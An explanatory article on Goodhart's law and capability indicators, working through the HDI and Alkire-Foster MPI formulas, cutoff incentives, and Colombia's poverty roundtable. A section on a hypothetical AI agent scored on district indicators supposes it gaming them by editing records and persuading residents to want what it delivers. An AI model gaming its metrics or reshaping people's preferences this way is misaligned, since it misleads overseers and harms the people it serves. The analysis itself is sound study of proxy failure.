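# Goodhart's law and capability indicators when AI optimizes measured wellbeing

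## Capabilities, indicators and Goodhart's law

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really free to do and be. Older approaches used people's income or how satisfied they feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered it in a series of articles in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others developed it. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once somebody uses it for control. The law is relevant to the capability approach whenever an institution tries to widen people's freedom by raising indicators of it, as governments and aid agencies have done for decades. Some writers now propose that AI systems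 should serve people's capabilities too, and these systems would have to rely on the same kind of indicators.

### Capability, functioning and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, educated or politically active. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning that the person has reason to value, whether or not she uses that freedom. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, illustrates the difference with two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has no alternative, while the other has chosen to fast for religious reasons. A medical examination would record the same functioning for both, even though only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

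Sen imagines a person who can choose among four styles of life, picks the first, and then loses access to the other three. Although she lives exactly as before, Sen thinks it "not absurd" to say that her standard of living has fallen. He grants that it is mostly right to judge living standards by functionings. He also warns against simply counting options, since their quality matters too.

A conversion factor is a personal, social or environmental condition that affects how far a resource gives someone a capability. The stock example is a bicycle, which gives a person mobility if she has learned to ride (personal), her neighbours tolerate women on bicycles (social) and there are decent roads (environmental). The same conditions separate real from formal freedom. A citizen may have an undisputed right to vote but live 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and have no car. Ratti and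 Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, apply the idea to schooling by imagining a law that requires every child to attend school until eighteen. The law may not expand the capabilities its drafters intended where local custom disapproves of older girls in classrooms, or where the terrain cuts a village off from the school.

### Adaptive preferences and AI

Capability theorists do not rely on asking people whether they are satisfied, though this would be much simpler, because people's preferences can be adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person's limited circumstances have shaped, so satisfying it may hide a deprivation. Sen describes someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. People with little hope limit their desires to what they can get, and may well satisfy them. Sen accepts desires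 as evidence of what people value, but argues that this evidence is biased against those who have least. He answers the charge of paternalism by distinguishing contentment from judgment. A person can say that she still values what she lacks, even if she has learned to be happy without it. Discounting her cheerfulness does not raise the issue of paternalism, as overruling her judgment of her own life would.

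AI makes this problem harder because the system may itself shape what people want. Much research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, aims at satisfying human preferences, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts preference change among the problems with that aim. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, warned that a system guided by people's choices could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination, since people who have had little learn to ask for little. He considered aligning AI with people's objective interests instead and suggested capability-based metrics as one way to define them, though he judged this goal incomplete because it does not settle how to weigh one person's claims against another's. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that a system can become very good at satisfying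 wants that it helped to induce, and locates value in durable capabilities. A system scored on satisfaction can succeed by improving lives or by lowering expectations, and lowering expectations may be easier. The focus on capabilities remains a minority view, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes the capability approach's influence on AI ethics as limited. Capabilities are also harder to observe than satisfaction. Ratings and clicks give some evidence of satisfaction, but a freedom that nobody happens to use leaves hardly any evidence, so the system needs indicators, measured quantities that stand for capabilities it cannot observe directly.

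### A district and four numbers

Most indicators in use measure functionings or the means to them, partly because functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is true of much of the Human Development Index (HDI), the United Nations Development Programme's index of health, education and income, and of the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which counts overlapping deprivations household by household. In 1985, Sen also used such indicators to compare China with India. The World Bank's national income figures implied that India had been far richer per head than China in 1960, which no account of the period supported. Life expectancy (sixty-seven years in China against fifty-five in India) and literacy (over two-thirds against about a third) gave him a clearer picture. He also noted that China had done worse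 in two respects that these two measures would not reveal, the famine of 1959–61 and its citizens' lack of access to varied sources of news.

Sen was describing two countries. Suppose instead that a government instructs an AI system to raise education, health, political participation and free time in a single district, and scores the system on four indicators: average years of schooling, the share of residents who survive to a given age, election turnout, and the weekly hours residents have free of paid work and household duties. These indicators are now targets because the system's objective depends on them.

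Each of the four indicators can give the same value for people with very different options, as with the person who fasts and the person who starves. A woman who has cut her working week in order to paint and a man who has just lost his job may report the same number of free hours. Turnout counts residents who voted because they cared about the result together with those who voted because they feared a fine. A single indicator also can't show whether a person can have two things at once. The encyclopedia describes a low-skilled single parent who could take a job that feeds her family or stay at home and give her children the care they need, but could not do both. A system that checks income and time for care separately may count both as available to her.

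### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave a shorter version in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar idea. He held that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt that indicator, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

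Goodhart's law, Strathern's sentence and Campbell's law make different claims, though people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's law concerns a relation between two quantities, such as years of schooling and the ability to read, and it can hold even if nobody cheats. Strathern's sentence omits the relation and makes the failure all-or-nothing. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a target can lose half its value as a measure and still be better than a guess. Campbell's law allows for degrees of failure, concerns people under pressure, and includes damage to the activity itself. If a district rewards schools for exam results, Goodhart's law predicts that the results will become less informative, and Campbell's law predicts that the teaching may also get worse.

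### Four mechanisms

None of these statements explains how the breakdown happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it keeps the options for which M is at least some threshold *c*. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimization makes the statistical relation between M and G collapse.

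**Regressional.** In the simplest case the metric is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Selecting for high M then selects for noise too. Suppose the system uses a single year's exam averages to find the district's best schools and copy their methods. The top schools scored well partly because they teach well and partly because they had a lucky year. If quality and luck are independent, follow normal distributions and contribute equally to the spread of scores, a school that scores 20 points above average is, in expectation, only 10 points better than average. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four. It is also fairly mild, because the top schools are still, on the whole, better than the rest.

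**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relation that holds in ordinary conditions fails at extreme values of the metric. In a hungry district, people who eat more calories are better nourished, and the system may learn this correctly from the records. If it then pushes average intake far beyond the recorded range, the extra calories produce obesity. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The system may have learned a rule that is too simple but close enough within the recorded range. Or the relation itself may change past a certain point, in which case even a perfect account of the recorded range would not predict what happens beyond it.

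**Causal** Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests on which pupils' scores are correlated. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes one of the shared causes of the scores, so one score is then likely to be a weaker guide to the other. The regulator may also interfere at a step between the goal and the metric. Illness sends people to clinics, and clinics record cases, so recorded cases normally give some idea of a district's health. Closing a clinic reduces recorded cases without making residents healthier, and may make them sicker. In the crudest variant, the regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

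**Adversarial.** The fourth mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. If the district pays hospitals according to the share of their patients who survive, a hospital can raise its share by turning away the gravest cases. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" under this heading. The latter is named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill for the reward. The mechanism can depend on who acts. An altered grade is a causal failure when the teacher is the regulator, but an adversarial one when the teacher is trying to meet a target set by someone else.

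### False reporting and empty change

An indicator is inflated when it rises without a matching rise in the capability it stands for. The four mechanisms can cause this in two ways. In false reporting, the record does not match the facts, as with the altered grade or a pupil on the school register who does not exist. In real but empty change, the record is accurate. The pupils really did score higher on the test, but because they had practised taking tests. Similarly, a clerk who inspected every carcass in the cobra story would have found the accounts correct, even as the number of live cobras went up.

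Checking records against facts can catch the first kind of inflation but does little to catch the second. Capabilities add a complication that most targets lack. When a firm rewards its staff for sales, the sale is more or less what it wants. In the district, a real change in functioning can leave freedom unchanged or reduce it. A heavy fine for not voting would raise turnout with real votes, but the resident who lives 200 kilometres from the polling station would be no freer than before and would have to pay either the fine or the fare. Force-feeding the person who fasts for religious reasons would likewise improve the district's nutrition figures without making that person freer.

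### Adviser, allocator, agent

How much of this a system can bring about depends on what its operators let it do. It may advise officials, comparing policies and recommending some of them, while the officials make the decisions. It may allocate a budget, moving money among schools and clinics according to the indicators. Or it may act autonomously in the district, enrolling pupils, booking appointments and writing to voters. Ruan, drawing on work by the economist Perrier, similarly divides the roles of AI systems into tools, delegates and strategic actors.

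When officials follow the adviser's rankings, noise and extrapolation can mislead them, although an official who knows the district may notice that the "best" school has only eleven pupils, too few for a reliable score. Once the system allocates money, head teachers and hospital managers also have a reason to manipulate their figures. Adversarial failures then become likely even if the system's calculations are correct, and the system may reward those who manipulate their figures most effectively.

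An autonomous agent can take each of these routes by itself, including editing the records directly if it has permission. What it finds will depend on optimization pressure, meaning how widely and how hard it searches for ways to raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Goodhart effects especially critical for AI because these effects become more important as more power goes into optimizing the proxy. The agent can also influence residents' preferences, for example by persuading people who lost their jobs that they wanted the free hours all along. This would bring back the shaped preferences that its designers had turned to capabilities to avoid.

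## How the human development and poverty indices are computed, and what raises them most cheaply

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), and it publishes the global Multidimensional Poverty Index jointly with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI). Both formulas are public, and UNDP's *Documentation and downloads* page has worksheets that show how to calculate the HDI. A government, or an AI system scored on either index, can therefore work out in advance which change would improve its score for the least money. That change may do little for the people it is supposed to help.

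### The HDI formula

The HDI has three dimensions and four indicators. Health is life expectancy at birth. Education is the schooling that children starting school can expect, together with the schooling that adults aged 25 and over have had on average. The standard of living is gross national income (GNI) per person, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Since years and dollars can't be averaged directly, UNDP first turns each indicator into an index between 0 and 1:

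index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these minimum and maximum values, known as goalposts:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 |
| GNI per person (2021 dollars) | $100 | $75,000 |

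UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one, and the maximum expected schooling at 18 years because that is roughly enough for a master's degree. For income, it takes the natural logarithm of the actual, minimum and maximum values before applying the formula. It does this because it treats each index as a proxy for capabilities and assumes that each extra dollar expands them less than the one before. Income per person above $75,000 adds nothing to the score.

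UNDP then takes the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the two schooling indices to get a single education index, and the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The technical notes use Benin as their worked example. In 2023 it had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, 10.4 expected and 3.2 mean years of schooling, and an income of $3,806 per person. Its indices were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which give an HDI of 0.515. That is below 0.550, so UNDP classes it as low human development.

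### Why UNDP changed the average in 2010

Before its 2010 report, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three dimension indices, so a gain of 0.1 in income exactly cancelled a loss of 0.1 in health, however bad health already was. The 2010 report switched to the geometric mean, which makes it harder to offset neglect of one dimension with success in the others. For example, a country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean as a country with 0.7 in every dimension, but its geometric mean is lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.70.

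Under the geometric mean, the effect of a small rise in one index is proportional to 1 divided by that index, so the same rise adds most to the HDI when it comes in the weakest dimension. Adding 0.05 to Benin's education index would raise its HDI by about 0.021, while adding 0.05 to its health index would raise it by about 0.013. Under the old arithmetic mean, either would have added about 0.017. This greater sensitivity to the weakest dimension is useful if the low index reflects a real deprivation and the rise a real improvement, but it is a problem if that dimension also contains the indicator that is easiest to inflate.

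Any formula that combines income and survival implies a rate of exchange between them, and the economist Martin Ravallion criticised the rates implied by the geometric mean soon after the HDI adopted it. In Benin, one more year of life expectancy raises the HDI as much as about $355 more income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000 per person, the equivalent is about $6,500. These sums are fairly similar as shares of income (9 per cent and 11 per cent), and UNDP doesn't present them as the value of anybody's life. But an optimizer choosing between a clinic and a factory would act on the exchange rate even if nobody meant it as a valuation.

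### One more year of expected schooling

Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 65, 10 expected years of schooling and 6 mean years. Its education index is

(10/18 + 6/15) / 2 = 0.478

One more expected year of schooling raises the education index to 0.506, an increase of 5.8 per cent. This multiplies the HDI by the cube root of 1.058, a rise of about 1.9 per cent. To get the same rise through health, the country must add 2.6 years to its life expectancy, which is 5.8 per cent of the 45 years it already has above the minimum of 20. This comparison holds at any level of income because the income index cancels out. The table also gives the equivalent rise in income for a country as poor as Benin.

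| Change that raises the HDI by about 1.9 per cent | How soon it can happen |
|---|---|
| 1 more expected year of schooling | As soon as more pupils enrol |
| 0.83 more mean years of schooling | Mostly as better-schooled people reach 25 |
| 2.6 more years of life expectancy | Usually over several years |
| 24 per cent more income per person | Usually over several years |

Expected schooling can move so fast because UNDP's figure depends on enrolment. As EdexLive's *India enters high human development category as expected years of schooling reach 13* (2026) explains, it measures how long a child who starts school today is likely to stay in education, based on current enrolment patterns. Statisticians in effect add up the enrolment rates at each age, so if enrolment rises by ten percentage points at each of ten ages, expected schooling rises by one year. This can happen without any child attending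 a lesson or learning to read. Schools may invent pupils, which is false reporting, or they may accurately register real children who enrol in September but leave by November and so get little schooling.

The geometric mean does not stop gains in children's expected years of schooling from offsetting low mean years among adults, because UNDP still combines the two figures arithmetically. UNDP chose this deliberately. Many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school, and UNDP thought progress for children should fully make up for the adults' low figure. The 2010 revision also replaced adult literacy, which recorded something people could do, with mean years of schooling.

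UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists 19.8 expected years of schooling for Türkiye, against 9.0 mean years among its adults. A gap like this can arise without a country inflating the indicator, since children in any country that has recently built schools and universities can expect more education than their parents received. Türkiye's HDI of 0.853 fits the formula only if expected schooling is capped at 18 years, so higher enrolment would not raise it further.

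India's figures are more informative because they cover a decade of change. Between 2015 and 2025 its HDI rose from 0.632 to 0.700, just enough to enter UNDP's "high" category. According to EdexLive, expected schooling rose by 0.7 years, mean schooling by 1.6 years and life expectancy by 3.2 years, while income per person rose from $6,419 to $10,332. Under the HDI formula with the 2025 goalposts, education accounts for about 43 per cent of the index's proportional rise. Expected schooling, the easiest indicator to inflate, accounts for only about a quarter of education's share, or about 11 per cent of the total rise. Mean schooling accounts for the rest of education's share, though it also measures years of schooling rather than learning.

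Global figures also offer some evidence that governments are not generally padding their school registers to climb the HDI ranking. Expected schooling has fallen in nearly a third of countries, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the global HDI at just 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020. One extra expected year of schooling would add about 0.011 to the HDI of the country in the example if its income were the same as Benin's, so the temptation to pad is considerable. The likely explanation is that little money depends on the HDI for most governments, which makes it an indicator that people watch but only weakly a target.

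### From national averages to households

A national average doesn't show who gained. A year of schooling adds the same amount to the HDI whether it goes to someone who has had none or to someone about to start a second degree. UNDP therefore also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which discounts each dimension according to how far, in per cent, its geometric mean across people falls below its arithmetic mean. If one person earns $2,000 and another $8,000, the arithmetic mean is $5,000 and the geometric mean $4,000, so the discount is 20 per cent. For India, the three discounts reduce the HDI from 0.700 to 0.490.

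Even the adjusted index can't show whether the same people are ill, unschooled and poor, as UNDP acknowledges in its technical notes. Detecting such overlaps requires all the data on each person to come from a single survey, and many countries have no suitable survey. The MPI is based on these overlaps, which are identified from household surveys.

### The Alkire-Foster method

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster designed the method behind the MPI and published it in 2011. It has six steps.

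1. Choose the indicators, and for each one a standard below which a household counts as deprived.
2. Give every household a 1 for each indicator in which it is deprived and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Multiply these by the indicators' weights, which sum to 1, and add them up. The total is the household's deprivation score.
4. Compare the score with the poverty cutoff. Households at or above it are poor.
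5. Set the scores of all other households to zero, which Alkire and Foster call censoring.
6. Calculate the headcount ratio H, the share of people who are poor, and the intensity A, the average score among the poor. The index is their product: MPI = H × A.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) uses ten indicators. The two for health (nutrition and child mortality) and the two for education (years of schooling and school attendance) each have a weight of 1/6. The six for living standards (cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets) each have a weight of 1/18. People count as poor if the weights of the indicators they are deprived in add up to at least one third, or 6/18. By this definition, 1.2 billion people are poor, which is 18.9 per cent of the population of the 108 countries covered. The method also works with other indicators and weights,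 and India and Colombia have their own national MPIs.

Here is how it works for five imaginary households of equal size:

| Household | Deprived in | Score | Score after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity | 1/18 | 0 |
| 2 | Fuel, sanitation, water, housing, assets | 5/18 | 0 |
| 3 | School attendance, fuel, sanitation, housing | 6/18 | 6/18 |
| 4 | Nutrition, years of schooling, fuel, sanitation, water | 9/18 | 9/18 |
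| 5 | Everything except electricity and assets | 16/18 | 16/18 |

Three of the five are poor, so H is 60 per cent. Their average score is 31/54, so A is 57.4 per cent. The MPI is 0.6 × 0.574 = 0.344. Adding up the last column and dividing by five gives the same number.

Without the cutoff, household 1 would count as poor because it has no electricity, even though its members may have chosen to live that way. Few people choose to go without schooling, clean water and enough food all at once, so requiring several deprivations gives better, though still indirect, evidence that a household lacks real options.

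### The incentive at the cutoff

Now suppose that an official has the money for one private latrine, which would end one household's deprivation in sanitation.

| Who gets the latrine | H | A | MPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 57.4% | 0.344 |
| Household 2 | 60% | 57.4% | 0.344 |
| Household 3 | 40% | 69.4% | 0.278 |
| Household 4 | 60% | 55.6% | 0.333 |
| Household 5 | 60% | 55.6% | 0.333 |

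The latrine takes 1/18 off each household's deprivation score. Household 3 is exactly at the cutoff, so its score drops from 6/18 to 5/18 and it no longer counts as poor. Censoring then sets its score to zero, although it still lacks decent housing and clean fuel and has a child out of school. Its contribution to the index therefore falls by the full 6/18, while household 5's falls by 1/18. An official who wants a lower MPI gets six times the reduction from helping the least poor of the poor as from helping the poorest.

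A more patient official might plan to lift household 5 over the line as well. Removing 11/18 of its deprivations would count as a reduction of 16/18, or about 1.5 units of reduction for each unit of work. The ratio is 6 for household 3 and 2.25 for household 4, so the poorest household would still come last.

The index can even improve when the poorest lose something. If the official lets household 5's electricity connection lapse and spends the savings on household 3's latrine, household 5's deprivation score rises to 17/18, but household 3 is no longer counted as poor, and the MPI falls from 0.344 to 0.289.

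A target on H alone is worse, because the official gets no credit for helping household 5 until deprivations with a combined weight of 11/18 are gone. Household 5 can also get poorer without raising H, since it is already counted as poor. The full MPI falls a little with each improvement for the poorest and rises a little with each setback, which is the main reason for multiplying H by A. The Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN member states adopted for 2030, nonetheless use a headcount. Target 1.2 is to cut the proportion of people in poverty by at least half.

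Countries that reduced the headcount didn't necessarily do so by targeting households near the poverty line. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that Eswatini's headcount fell from 38.7 to 8.0 per cent in fifteen years, which a government would struggle to achieve by helping only those households, although the headcount doesn't measure how far past the line households have moved. Officials also rarely know which households are near the line, because the surveys behind the MPI cover only a sample. The AI system in the district might well be able to identify them. If it can combine school registers, clinic records and utility accounts, it can estimate a score for every household and sort them by distance from the cutoff.

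The definitions of the individual indicators allow further shortcuts. A household is not deprived in years of schooling if one member has completed six years, so once a brother has done so, a system can neglect his sisters' schooling without affecting this indicator. A household is deprived in school attendance if any school-aged child is out of school, so enrolling only one of two such children changes nothing. A household with an electricity connection counts as having electricity, even if the power is rarely on. Deprivation in child mortality ends five years after the death, without any action by officials.

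### What the designers reply

Besides the index itself, UNDP and OPHI publish H and A separately. They also report how many people are in severe poverty, with deprivation scores of one half or more, and how many are vulnerable, with scores between one fifth and one third. About a fifth of India's population is vulnerable, according to Mahapatra's *238 million Indians are multidimensionally poor* (2026).

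These figures would show what the official did by giving the latrine to household 3. The headcount falls by one household, but the number of vulnerable households rises by one and severe poverty stays at two out of five. Intensity rises from 57.4 to 69.4 per cent, which suggests that the people who left poverty were the ones closest to leaving it. Intensity is useful only as a diagnosis, because an official rewarded for lowering it would have a reason to keep household 3 poor.

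The third reply is to report uncensored deprivation rates, the share of all people who lack something, whether or not they count as poor. In the example, four of the five households lack adequate sanitation. A latrine for any one of them reduces the rate from 80 to 60 per cent, so household 3 no longer has an advantage. But the poorest also lose any priority, and an official rewarded on these rates would build latrines wherever they are cheapest, probably close to a road.

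A formula that added up the squares of the poor households' scores could do better. The latrine would then earn 36 points (in units of 1/324) if given to household 3 and 31 if given to household 5, which is almost even, but household 4 would lose out, with only 17. Squaring would also make it impossible to split the total exactly into the parts due to sanitation, schooling and so on. Ministries like that breakdown because it shows each of them what to work on.

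All the published replies depend on somebody reading the supplementary figures and caring about them. A minister who has to face journalists may well do so. But if an optimizer's objective contains only the MPI, those figures won't affect its behaviour unless the operators add them to the objective or check them before they pay out.

The headline figure can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with policy. The number of people in poverty was 51.5 million higher in the 2026 update than in the previous one, the first increase since the index began in 2010. In the 95 countries without a new survey, revised population estimates alone added 15.8 million. In Angola and Zambia the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose, so officials there would have met a target to reduce the share but missed a target to reduce the number.

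### What the indices leave out

UNDP has described human development since 1990 as a process of enlarging people's choices, and *UNDP's Human Development Indices and Data* (Hsu, Tapia and colleagues, 2026) still uses that phrase. The HDI covers a small part of this, and Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) calls it a simplification. The HDI has rough equivalents for two of the imaginary district's four indicators, schooling and survival, but none for election turnout or free hours. The MPI has no political indicator either, and it considers time only when it counts a household as deprived if fetching water takes 30 minutes or more. UNDP's separate Gender Inequality Index includes the shares of parliamentary seats held by women and men, but most people never hold such a seat.

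An omission from an index matters more once the index becomes a target. If residents work seventy hours a week, their income and the HDI go up, but the formula doesn't count the free time they have lost. The HDI also leaves out political freedom, so a government could cancel elections without lowering its country's score.

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index includes both time use and political participation. The Centre for Bhutan Studies built it on the Alkire-Foster method, with 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains. Despite the name, most of it has little to do with mood. Time use is one domain, with one indicator for work and another for sleep. Interviewers ask people what they did the day before, and count unpaid work such as childcare along with paid work. Anyone who worked more than eight hours falls short on the work indicator. Political participation is part of the good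 governance domain, and depends on whether people intend to vote in the next election and whether they attend community meetings.

The index reverses the poverty measure. Each indicator has a level that counts as sufficient, and a person is officially "happy" if she reaches it in about two thirds of the weighted indicators. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of people who are not yet happy and the average share of indicators in which they fall short. In the 2010 survey, these shares were 59.1 and 43.4 per cent, so the index stood at 1 − (0.591 × 0.434) = 0.743.

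Bhutan's index uses the same method, so it creates the same incentive at the cutoff. An official gains far more from helping someone just below the two-thirds line than someone a long way below it. The new indicators, like the old ones, record functionings, so a man who has lost his job passes the test for working hours, and a villager who goes to meetings because the headman takes attendance counts as a participant. But a government can't take away people's free time or their say in local affairs without affecting its score.

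## The case for using capability indicators as targets

Governments need some basis for deciding how to spend money, and designers of poverty indices argue that a flawed index is better than the alternatives. Sabina Alkire, who leads OPHI, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Multidimensional Poverty Measures as Relevant Policy Tools* (2018), she concedes that surveys miss people who live on the pavement, that interviewers lose concentration, and that the data may leave out violence, humiliation and disempowerment. She argues that a minister can still use an MPI to decide what to do next.

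### What the breakdown adds

The MPI can do this because a government can split it by indicator and by region. In Chad, 99 per cent of people in the region of Lac are poor, and 98 per cent in Wadi Fira, but the two regions need different help. In Wadi Fira, 90 per cent of people lack safe water, against 60 per cent in Lac, while child malnutrition is much worse in Lac.

Alkire also argues that income figures miss many people who are badly off. When Chile published its first national MPI in 2015, 14.4 per cent of its people were poor by income and 20.4 per cent by the new index, but only 5.5 per cent were poor by both. About 15 per cent of Chileans were poor only by the MPI, and a target for income poverty would have given the government no reason to help them. Costa Rica compared its budget with its new index in the same year and found that some of the indicators received no funding. Its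 president later decreed that budgets must reflect both income poverty and multidimensional poverty.

Capability indicators also let the public see who is responsible. Incomes rise for many reasons, so it is hard to credit or blame any one ministry for them, while school attendance and sanitation each have their own ministry.

The argument only requires that a capability indicator, once officials have done everything they can to raise it, leaves people better off than an income target would have. The indicator doesn't have to match the capability exactly and can overstate it somewhat.

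### Colombia's roundtable

Colombia turned every indicator in its national MPI into a target. The index, launched in 2011, applies the Alkire-Foster method to fifteen indicators in five equally weighted dimensions, with a cutoff of one third. *Indice de Pobreza Multidimensional* (2026), the documentation from Colombia's national statistics office, DANE, explains that the planners chose indicators partly for their direct link to government social policy. Each indicator's definition determines who is responsible for improving it.

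Juan Manuel Santos, who became president of Colombia in 2010, wanted concrete poverty goals in his four-year development plan. *National Roundtable and Dashboard for Poverty Reduction in Colombia* (Zavaleta and Angulo, 2017), a briefing published by OPHI, describes how the National Planning Department produced them by microsimulation, which means altering the records of individual households in a survey and recalculating the total. The planners first asked each ministry what it intended to spend, on what and for whom, and then worked out which indicators each project would affect. MPPN, a network of officials who use multidimensional poverty indices, gives the example of 70,000 homes for people in extreme poverty. The planners found households in the survey that met the programme's eligibility rules, picked among them at random if there were too many, and marked 70,000 inadequate houses as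 replaced. They did the same for every project and every year, which gave them a goal for each indicator and for the poverty headcount.

The simulation assumed that each project would work. Zavaleta and Angulo acknowledge that it left out indirect effects and any response by the households. The overall goal was also a headcount rather than the full MPI, so it gave officials little reason to start with the poorest.

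Santos chaired a roundtable that met at least twice a year from 2011, and ministers had to attend in person except on rare occasions. A dashboard showed a coloured dot beside each indicator. Red meant up to 10 per cent of the distance to the quarterly or yearly goal had been covered, yellow meant 10 to 25 per cent, and green meant anything more. These thresholds were generous, since a ministry could earn a green dot with nearly three quarters of the distance left. Each year, after the meeting on the survey results, the president explained the results to the press.

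Between annual surveys, the planners estimated progress from administrative records. For health insurance, they used the health ministry's monthly reports of new enrolments, so the ministry could improve its measured progress during the year by enrolling people. The survey provided a separate check because interviewers asked households directly.

Housing is the clearest case of the index changing a decision. The development plan called for a million new homes, 420,000 of them for people in extreme poverty. The housing minister proposed large projects that would reserve a share of homes for this group. When officials mapped the projects against the poverty data, they saw that the projects were planned for big cities, while most households in extreme poverty lived in the countryside. After a dispute between the housing, planning and finance ministries, the government changed its main programmes,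 including one that gave homes away, to reach the households counted as poor under the index.

A plain target of a million homes would not have exposed the mistake, because the minister could have met it by building only in cities. Zavaleta and Angulo don't report how many rural homes were built, so the episode is better evidence that the roundtable could redirect a ministry than that it improved rural housing. They also warn that the arrangement depended on the president's willingness to continue it.

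### Did ministries improve only what they could register?

Zavaleta and Angulo reproduce the government's figures for 2008 to 2012, along with its goals. The last column below comes from DANE's *En 2025, la incidencia de Pobreza Multidimensional en el país* (2026). It is only roughly comparable with the others, partly because DANE now draws its sample from a different census.

| Deprivation rate (per cent) | 2008 | 2011 | 2012 | Goal | 2025 |
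|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 24.2 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Barriers to health care when needed | 8.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Children out of school | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Children behind at school | 33.4 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 19.7 |
| Child labour | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| No formal employment | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| Long-term unemployment | 9.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 13.1 |

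Between 2008 and 2012, the deprivation rate for health insurance fell by about a quarter, while the rate for formal employment fell by less than one per cent. A ministry can insure people by enrolling them, but it can't give them formal jobs that way. Similarly, the share of households with children out of school fell by about a quarter, but the share with children who had fallen behind at school hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if officials concentrated on what they could register.

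Two of the other rows don't fit. Barriers to health care fell by the same proportion as lack of insurance, and child labour fell by a third, though no ministry can reduce either just by adding names to a list. Of the 6.3-point improvement in insurance, 5.2 points came by 2011, when the roundtable first met. In the following year, lack of insurance fell by 1.1 points and barriers to care by 1.6. It seems more likely that the state improved what it could pay for directly, whether or not this involved registration, and had little power over employers.

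Despite this difference in difficulty, insurance and formal employment each have a weight of 0.1 in the index, so an official gets the same credit for ending either deprivation. People can also get insurance without a formal job. According to the Observatorio del Mercado de Trabajo y la Seguridad Social's *Boletín N.° 17* (2026), 95.9 per cent of Colombians had health coverage at the end of 2025, and just over half of those covered belonged to the subsidised scheme.

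### Baselines, goals and the figure for 2025

Whether Colombia met its targets depends partly on which published version of them one uses.

| Source | Baseline | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Zavaleta and Angulo | 34.7% (2008) | 20.5% |
| MPPN, in one passage | 30.4% (2010) | 22.5% (2014) |
| MPPN, in another | 34.7% | 22.5%, in four years |
| Alkire | 35% | 22% (2014) |

The baselines are compatible because they come from different years of a falling series. Alkire's figures look like rounded figures from the second MPPN version. But poverty fell from 34.7 to 30.4 per cent between 2008 and 2010, so anyone who starts from 2008 credits the plan with about 4 points that came before it, a third of the 12.2-point difference between 34.7 and 22.5. The goal of 20.5 per cent, from a senior official's 2013 presentation, is harder to explain. It may be a misprint or a more ambitious version.

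Alkire writes that Colombia met its target for 2014 and a later target of 18 per cent for 2018. But DANE's *Pobreza multidimensional en Colombia* (2026) puts the 2018 rate at 19.1 per cent. Alkire's paper dates from June 2018, before a full-year figure could exist, so she presumably relied on an earlier one. DANE's current series also uses population projections from the 2018 census, which were not yet available to her.

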